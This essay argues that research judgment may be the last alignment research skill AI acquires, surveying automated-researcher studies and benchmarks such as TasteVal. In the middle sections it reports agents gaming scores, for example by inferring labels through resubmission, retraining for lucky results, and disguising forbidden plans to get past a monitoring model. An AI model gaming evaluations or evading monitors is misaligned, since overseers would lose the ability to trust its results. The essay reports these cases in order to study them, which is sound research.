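# Research judgment and taste as the last alignment research skill AI acquires

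## What research judgment is, and why AI might acquire it last

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. For several years, a prominent plan has been to hand much of this work to AI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out the best-known version in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align the far more capable systems that would follow. They gave themselves four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. A podcast interview from the same month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), describes the plan as building an AI researcher that people can trust, then having it solve the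 rest of the problem.

The idea has since become the standard view. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call it a leading proposal but argue that it could go catastrophically wrong. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls it AI labs' main alignment strategy.

The AI systems that might do this research are language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a computer cluster. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also train models on checkable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a test or a proof checker scores each attempt, and the training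 makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check reliably. Much of research is harder to check, and many researchers expect AI to be slowest to learn the parts that are hardest to check.

### Taste and technique

Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste, is the ability to make good open-ended research decisions before the answer is known. Its counterpart, execution, means carrying out research that someone has already specified, by writing code, searching the literature, running experiments, analysing data and writing up.

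*Research Taste Exercises* (2021), by the machine learning researcher Chris Olah, defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he widened the definition to include finding good ways to approach those problems, and contrasted taste with "technique, or execution". His example of technique is a chemist handling vials and pipettes; the equivalent in machine learning is skill at programming, training models and managing distributed computer systems. Olah thinks taste is probably harder to develop than technique, because a researcher may need months to find out whether an idea was good. The wider definition is more useful because a project can go wrong at any open-ended decision, not only the choice of topic.

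Judgment in this sense has five parts. The classic account of selecting problems is *You and Your Research*, a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986), who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming argued that large consequences don't make a problem important unless there is a "reasonable attack" on it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody had such an attack. He observed that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and wait for an idea that gives them a way to attack one.

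The other four parts make up experimental taste, the judgment a researcher uses after choosing a problem. Designing experiments means finding the comparison that would distinguish rival explanations. Predicting outcomes matters because nobody can run every experiment; Olah suggests practising on other people's work by predicting what an idea will yield and comparing that prediction with their results. Judging significance means recognising which results deserve attention. Hamming repeated a story, which he would not vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had gathered data that would have revealed nuclear fission but did not get round to analysing it because they were busy building more equipment.

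Research judgment also includes knowing when an approach is wrong. Hamming thought that great scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead and doubt it enough to notice its faults. He recalled that Darwin wrote down every piece of evidence against his own views because he would otherwise forget it. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes in *My Research Process* (2025) that many research insights are false by default, and that a researcher who does not actively resist bias risks producing worthless work. Sunk costs also make it harder to abandon an approach. Olah observes that people often start on a problem by circumstance and then cannot leave it. He advises them to stop every year or two, list the alternatives, and ask what they would choose if they were starting from scratch.

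### One project from start to finish

This example shows how judgment and execution alternate. Suppose a small team worries about coding agents that report a task finished when it is not. That worry is too broad to study, so the team's leader considers several questions and chooses to ask whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect when the model falsely reports success. Choosing that question is judgment, while the literature search that finds no earlier answer is execution, which an agent can do.

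The obvious experiment is to give the model a mixture of possible and impossible coding tasks and train the probe to separate true reports from false ones. But then every false report comes from an impossible task, and the probe could score well just by detecting impossible tasks. So the leader adds a group of impossible tasks on which the model correctly reports failure. Seeing the need for that group takes judgment, while most of the working days go to execution, which includes writing two thousand tasks, running the model on them, recording its internal activity and training the probe.

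Before committing the computing budget, the leader predicts that the probe will do well on code and worse elsewhere. This prediction is also a judgment, and it leads the team to test the probe on document summaries instead of repeating the coding test on five more models. The probe is right 94% of the time on new coding tasks and 58% of the time on summaries, where guessing would give 50%. An agent can compute both figures and draw the graph, but someone still has to decide which figure is the finding. A hurried team would publish the 94%. The leader thinks the 58% matters more, because a detector of false claims that works only on code is probably detecting something else.

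Three weeks of adjustments raise the 58% to 61%. Each adjustment is competently executed, but deciding to stop takes judgment. The leader suspects that the probe has learned to recognise tampering with the tests, which this model does when it cheats but not when it gives up. When an agent removes all the cases with tampering, the score on code falls to 60%, so the approach was wrong.

### Why alignment researchers need so much of it

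The team in the example spent three weeks trying to raise a number that was misleading them. In an April 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts kinds of research by how far a field can trust its numbers. In "number go up" work, a clear metric settles whether something is an improvement. His example is a model's error in predicting internet text. In normal science, such as biology or physics, people ask fuzzier questions about whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, but they keep correcting their answers through further experiments and formal methods. Conceptual research has neither a clear metric nor this kind of correction. People think and argue until they reach a view, and no later result shows who was right.

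The distinction matters for automation because developers can train a model directly on a reliable evaluation, or at least use one to see whether their changes are helping. Alignment includes every kind of work on Carlsmith's list. For example, researchers can count how often a model cheats on tests and reduce that number. Much of the rest resembles normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it because people have judged such work well in the past. He worries more about conceptual work on threat models, overall strategies, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. But he is unsure even about this work, since he already finds the best models decent at philosophy.

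In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work differently. Empirical alignment research designs and runs experiments, given some notion of the aim. Conceptual alignment research works out what the aim is and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular systems more aligned, for instance by auditing their training data. In practice, researchers design metrics and benchmarks alongside their experiments, and Cotton-Barratt calls this "often the hardest part" of empirical work. He nevertheless classes it as conceptual because it too lacks a verifiable signal of progress. If that is right, agents could take over nearly all of empirical alignment research and leave people with the hardest part. frmsaul expects much the same division, with humans deciding which metrics are worth maximising and why.

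Bowkis and colleagues explain why metrics are harder to choose in alignment than in capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, but an alignment researcher cannot let a possibly dangerous system do serious harm and count how often it does. The alignment researcher instead measures proxies, such as behaviour in staged tests or signals inside the model, and must judge how much a good result reveals about how the system would behave when it could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear evaluation criteria and that reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

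Leike (2026), in a post on X, agreed that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. A few months earlier, however, he had stressed in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have made progress measurable in several areas. One is automated auditing, in which one model tries to elicit misbehaviour from another and a third scores the result. Capabilities researchers also need taste, as Carlsmith points out, but alignment researchers depend on it considerably more.

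### The argument in four premises

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives perhaps the clearest case for expecting judgment to come last. Africa ranks alignment work from specified technical execution, through open-ended technical work and the turning of vague concerns into precise questions, up to strategic judgment about what the field should pursue, which he suspects AI will automate last of all. In general form the argument has four premises:

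1. Research divides into execution skills and judgment skills, and these are separable: a researcher or a machine can have one without the other.
2. AI is measurably better at execution than at judgment.
3. The causes of that gap will persist as AI improves.
4. If they persist, AI will acquire judgment last, and by long enough to matter.

Human researchers provide some evidence that judgment is separate from other research skills. Hamming wondered why friends at Bell Labs who worked at least as hard as he did had so little to show for it. He also noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short run, but ten years later did not quite know which problems were worth working on. The essay *Two rules for good research taste* describes taste as "entangled with, but distinct from" the knowledge of how to run projects and write papers. Jacob Pfau, a co-author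 of Bowkis, emphasizes the entanglement. In a reply to Leike that *Scalable oversight at Resolution* reproduces, Pfau argues that all of the work requires judgment, because a model writing research code makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to flag. In the invented project, the agent that recorded the model's internal activity also had to decide which parts of it to keep.

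The present gap between AI and human research judgment is easier to establish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that people are better, for now, at choosing which problems to work on, judging which results to trust and recognizing when a line of work will lead nowhere. In *TASTE*, a test of judging safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that a leading model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans.

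Whether the gap will last depends on its causes. Africa names five properties that decide how soon AI takes over a task: how easily the output can be verified, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many domains the work combines. Strategic judgment does badly on all five. Africa also lists developments that could prove the forecast wrong. Researchers might find new ways to check claims about alignment, or reasoning learned on checkable tasks might carry over to other tasks, in which case taste could turn out to be a kind of search that people perform too quickly to notice. Anthropic raises a similar possibility, that models will fail at taste for a time and then succeed, as they did with explaining jokes.

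### Last in order and late in time

The claim that AI will acquire research judgment last is about order and doesn't specify a date. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all specified execution in alignment within 6 to 12 months, but expected no substantial automation of taste within 18 months. Both forecasts could be correct even if the two events were only six months apart. Judgment could also come late without coming last, if some execution task took as long to automate. Anyone planning research therefore needs to know how long the gap would last and what problems it would cause.

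A short calculation gives a sense of the cost. Take a project of 100 working days, of which judgment fills 20 and execution 80. AI makes execution ten times faster and does nothing for judgment. The 80 days shrink to 8, the project takes 28 days, and the overall speed-up is 100/28, or about 3.6 times. In general, if judgment takes a share *j* of the original time and execution becomes *s* times faster, then

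overall speed-up = 1 / (*j* + (1 − *j*)/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1/*j*, which is 5 when *j* is 20%. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. Judgment also grows to 71% of the project, taking 20 of the remaining 28 days.

The 20% is an assumption, and the overall speed-up depends heavily on it. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike puts taste-based decisions at "a very small fraction" of the time his colleagues at Anthropic spend on alignment research. If the share were 5%, making execution ten times faster would make the whole project 6.9 times faster, and even instant execution would make it only 20 times faster. AI could also speed up judgment itself. Africa expects something like a doubling from using AI as a sparring partner when researchers turn vague concerns into precise questions. If all judgment went twice as fast, the 100-day project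 with the original 20% share would take 18 days, a speed-up of 5.6 times.

The formula also assumes the choice of projects stays fixed, but easier execution may change it. Leike suggests that models could try many things, including ones a person with taste would skip, and that researchers could then filter the findings. How well this works depends on the filter. A filter that selects for high scores would have kept the probe that was right 94% of the time.

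## What AI agents can do when the problem and the score are given

AI agents do their best research when people have already chosen the problem and written a rule for scoring the answer. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 provide a baseline. OpenAI built *MLE-bench* (2024) from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. An agent trains a model and submits predictions, and its score is ranked against those of the original human entrants. The best agent at the time, running on OpenAI's o1-preview, scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

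PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, requires agents to reproduce the results of machine learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent scored 21% across 20 papers. On three of those papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates reached 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 reached 27%.

RE-Bench, from November 2024, shows how much such comparisons depend on the time allowed. It has seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they stopped improving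 sooner. One agent still produced a faster GPU program than any of the experts did.

One possible explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Such an agent would find those quickly and then run out, and a second run would mostly find the same ones. People start slowly but keep finding improvements.

### The crossover in 2026

The same pattern held in 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most prolific estimated how long their improvements took, which works out to about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

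Six models then worked on the speedrun without human help, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for GPU time and for running the model itself. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when researchers remeasured their solutions. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Opus 4.8 was at least as cost-effective as a human contributor up to a budget of about $3,300, beyond which people would have achieved more for the same money. For GPT-5.5, the break-even point was $2,300. These break-even points are rough because nobody knows exactly what human progress costs. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, the break-even point for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

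Agents can go further when they have more computing power and a narrower task. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU hours, the best agent needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Few human contributors could run that many experiments.

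### Shallow and deep improvements

The speedrun also shows what kinds of improvement agents find. A shallow improvement changes a setting or adopts an existing software library. A moderate one requires expertise to adapt a known technique. A deep one introduces a new idea or brings one over from a distant field. Very occasionally, a deep idea spreads well beyond the contest, as the Muon optimizer did when developers used it to train the large Chinese model Kimi K2.

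By March 2026 the contest had produced a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21, and deeper changes account for the remaining factor of 1.5. So an agent that never had a deep idea could in principle have supplied most of the speed-up. These figures overstate the contribution of shallow work, though, because many of the early changes imported techniques that other researchers had spent years inventing.

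AI agents shared the credit for four of the 77 records up to that point, and all four were shallow or moderate. Recent human contributors' records look much the same, and four records are too few to tell the two groups apart. In the $10,000 runs, the contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' changes worth accepting, but considered most of them adjustments of settings that would be less useful for other models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) classified 540 submissions by AI models to its own benchmark and found none with a component new to the literature, but it found none among the human experts' submissions either.

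Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested invention more directly with an evaluation called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how recent models tried to match the gains from a human invention they had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The result is poor, but it comes from a single invention, and researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked unusually well.

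*When AI Designs AI* (2026) is broader and reports more mixed results. Of 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material, 10 matched or beat the best human method. Eight of the ten were on one task, recognising emotions in text. On a forecasting task, the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's. Agents in 2026 could sometimes match the best human methods on a scored problem, but success on one problem was a poor predictor of success on another.

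### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Alignment researchers have fewer ready-made scores than the speedrun's contributors, so researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme began two studies by building a score. They then handed the rest of the work to automated alignment researchers, agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments by themselves.

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples and makes mistakes. The task is to train a stronger model using those labels so that it ends up better than its teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered:

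gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat replies, where the model must predict which of two replies people prefer. They recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days. The agents chose their own experiments and shared findings and code, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

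The contest was uneven because the agents had far more working hours and could invent methods while the authors tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their gains may have come from fitting the test. Wen and colleagues' tests of the methods in other settings are better evidence. The best method also worked for judging mathematical and coding answers, but another worked only for the mathematical ones. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

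The agents also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit, and infer the correct label from the change in score. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak teacher.

Agents improved faster and finished higher when humans gave each one a different research direction. Agents left to choose for themselves crowded into a few approaches. The directions were short and vague. One example, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026), was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already knows without giving it labels. More detailed instructions seemed to make results worse. In informal trials, agents did less well when they had to follow a fixed workflow or work through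 specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice.

### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model by training it. They worked in a loop:

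1. The agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper before seeing any result, so that it cannot adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. A monitoring model checks the code against the paper and the rules, which forbid training on benchmark data or on the output of a stronger model.
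4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.
6. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried.

The loop runs for up to 48 hours. Each failure has three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed. It then combines these shares with a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This pushes agents towards methods that improve the behaviour generally.

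Literature work matters in this loop. Four agents write the initial survey, and when Chen and colleagues removed that stage from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. OpenScholar, a system released in 2024 that searches 45 million scientific papers and writes answers with citations, provides better evidence that AI can synthesise literature well. Experts compared its answers with answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only 32% of the time when it ran without the search system.

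The fixes also worked on tests the agents had not seen. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had withheld. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the automated audits.

The check for side effects was weaker. It rejected a method only if a capability fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come with a larger loss of usefulness than the headline results suggest.

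Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a lower rate than the weak-to-strong study might suggest. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt, but they caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

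They also tested whether a model can align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is closer to real practice than fixing small open models, though people again supplied the audit.

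### Do the agents need expert ideas?

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed 30 training methods, covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

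This doesn't show that agents are better researchers. The team implemented each human idea as written, and the people who proposed it couldn't see the result and try again. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck also inflated it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable.

But they ran another experiment that avoids this problem. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, one idea per run, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then improve it, combine it with others, or drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups had the same feedback and the same computing budget for each attempt, so the human ideas now got the refinement they had missed before. The two groups reached about the same scores. If the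 agents lacked an expert's sense of where to look, the runs that started from human ideas should have scored higher.

That result counts against the view that agents need expert direction, at least for choosing a method once the problem is fixed. It suggests that an experienced researcher's particular idea added little to what the agents could get from published work and their own trials. The agents still drew on human expertise, since every run began with a survey of papers that people had written. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger researchers might have added more.

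Different starting directions did help in the weak-to-strong study, but the benefit came from keeping the agents spread out, and the directions were too vague to carry much expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks by giving five agents five different human ideas. The agents started with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly higher. Opus 4.8 may also have needed less help than Opus 4.6. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which of these explains the different results.

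Quick trials probably explain much of the result. An agent that can test 150 methods has less need of a good first guess, and Wen and colleagues wonder whether such work requires taste at all or "just diversity". The answer depends on how long each trial takes. At 30 minutes each, 150 trials take 75 GPU hours. If each took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks, and a researcher who could rule out most of the methods in advance would be very valuable. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder alignment failures to require long trials, because they may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

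### What people still supplied

In both studies, people chose the problem, the metric and the test a method had to pass before anyone would trust it. These choices shaped the results. Chen and colleagues found that when agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the decision to combine several made the findings useful. Before accepting any benchmark, the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. They also picked failures that other researchers already knew how to measure. A new kind of misbehaviour would have had no benchmark, so the agents would have had no score to improve.

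Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Some questions are hard to design an evaluation for. frmsaul thinks agents can already take on scored tasks, such as making models resist jailbreaks, but that it is much harder to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Most ordinary research work has no agreed score either, and the latest models do worse at it than their benchmark results suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of general capability.

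## Designing the next experiment

Choosing experiments well matters most when trials are too slow or expensive to run 150 of them. This skill is the core of experimental taste, and the part of research judgment where AI has the best results so far. TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, measures how much progress a researcher makes on a fixed problem with a fixed amount of computing time. The best model they tested used that time more than twice as efficiently as human experts.

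### Separating the ideas from the code

Most benchmarks score ideas and implementation together, so an agent with weak ideas but fast, clean code may outscore one with better ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two by splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, which can be a model or a human expert, decides what to try and interprets the results but never writes or runs the code. The Coder carries out each experiment and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

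This arrangement would fail if the Coder contributed ideas of its own. So when a description leaves out something important, the Coder must declare the experiment failed instead of filling the gap. Its reports may contain results but no explanations or suggestions. Two monitoring models enforce these rules. One rejects proposals that leave research decisions to the Coder or dictate the details of the code. The other checks the reports for advice and for scores that the Researcher should not see.

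The eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts, which is also an alignment problem. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions cannot leak into training data, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher has about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but every language counts equally in the score, which is the model's average prediction error.

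A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating all the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher might then cut the repetition, filter out spam or change the order of the documents, each of which takes GPU time to test.

Each run has 40 hours on a single H100, a GPU widely used for training AI, and the Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. Only time when the GPU is busy counts toward the 40 hours, but the whole run, including time spent thinking, is limited to 120 hours. During the run the Researcher sees its score on a validation set. The final result comes from a hidden test set, which makes it harder to win by fitting the visible data.

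To compare the models with humans, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature first. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same budget and the same Coder as the models, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, while the models' figures are averages over six runs per task, so a typical model run is compared with the best of about three people.

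### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

The compute multiplier compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert baseline needs to reach that score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it

In the worked example, the expert uses all 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, so the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. When the model is weaker than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of the budget, or just under three hours, to match o1's full-budget score.

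The performance multiplier compares final results, regardless of how long they took. A deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. The model in the example keeps improving after it overtakes the expert and ends at 1.5, so its performance multiplier is 1.5/1 = 1.5.

A model's overall compute multiplier is a geometric mean over runs and tasks. If a model is four times as efficient as the experts on one task and a quarter as efficient on another, the two cancel out and it scores 1. Comparing models directly with the experts works badly when the models are much better or worse than them. For instance, once a model has beaten the best human score, the ratio depends only on how soon it did so, not on how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results into multiples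 of the expert baseline.

Measuring taste in GPU hours makes it comparable with hardware. Getting the same result in half the GPU hours is equivalent to using a GPU that runs twice as fast. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an essay from December 2025 that predates TasteVal, describes taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more with less compute. Forecasters want such a number for their models of how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

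### Past the expert baseline

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These results show the range:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
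| Best human attempt | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, since the intervals for the next three include 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude from task to task. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the tasks, but this hardly affects the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn rescored everyone on the other seven, its multiplier was 2.25.

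An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time, and an expert's run cost $9,123. The model might do even better with an expert's budget.

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The statistical test places the change on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, though a nearby release would fit almost as well. When Jaffe and Sherburn refitted the trend under other assumptions, the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. They trust the trend more than the individual multipliers, because the choice of tasks tends to raise or lower all the models' scores together.

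Final scores show no such acceleration. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the test found no significant break.

### Why efficiency can accelerate when scores do not

Both trends can hold because extra computing time brings diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to an expert's score, which is 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model with a compute multiplier of 2 reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and, if its returns diminish in the same way, 1.1 after 40. A model with a multiplier of 4 reaches 1.2 in the same 40 hours. The second model is twice as efficient as the first, but its final score is only 9% higher.

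Scores rise faster early in a run. Weak models' final scores fall in this early range, where an expert needs only a few more hours to get a much better score. The published figures fit this pattern. Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier rose 1.7-fold. Between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by only 3%, while the compute multiplier rose 1.8-fold.

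Steady progress in final scores would therefore look like accelerating progress in compute multipliers as models approached and passed the experts. Some of the break in December 2025 may come from the shape of these curves, so models' taste may not have started improving nearly five times as fast. The faster trend still matters to a laboratory that is short of GPUs, which gains a great deal from reaching the same result in half the time. The final scores, where Opus 5.5 leads by 14%, are a better measure of whether models find much better solutions than people do.

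### How models and experts spend 40 hours

Older models tended to find one valid solution and then adjust its settings until time ran out. Newer ones keep finding improvements for longer: 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. On RE-Bench in 2024, human experts overtook the agents when both had more time. But Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear sign that more time would let experts overtake the agents on TasteVal.

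The experts were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human runs measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. People usually changed one thing at a time, but Fable 5.1 packed several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through. The experts cancelled 5.4 experiments per run on average, and Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6.

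More thinking between experiments seems to improve these habits. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could idle while an experiment ran. On six of the tasks, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as it was at ordinary maximum effort, and cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. But in the transcripts, the model now often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and read more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.25. Its training had not changed, so at least some of its apparent lack of taste came from not stopping to think.

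Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the split between Researcher and Coder was holding models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it got as a Researcher. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often and cost about half as much.

The split may have been harder on people, because researchers who normally write and inspect their own code had to describe every experiment in words for someone else. The monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' proposals per run, mostly for missing details, but only 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the format. Still, Jaffe and Sherburn only tested a model, not the experts, without a separate Coder. If experts would also do better writing their own code, Opus 5.5's lead is smaller than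 2.3.

### Combining known techniques

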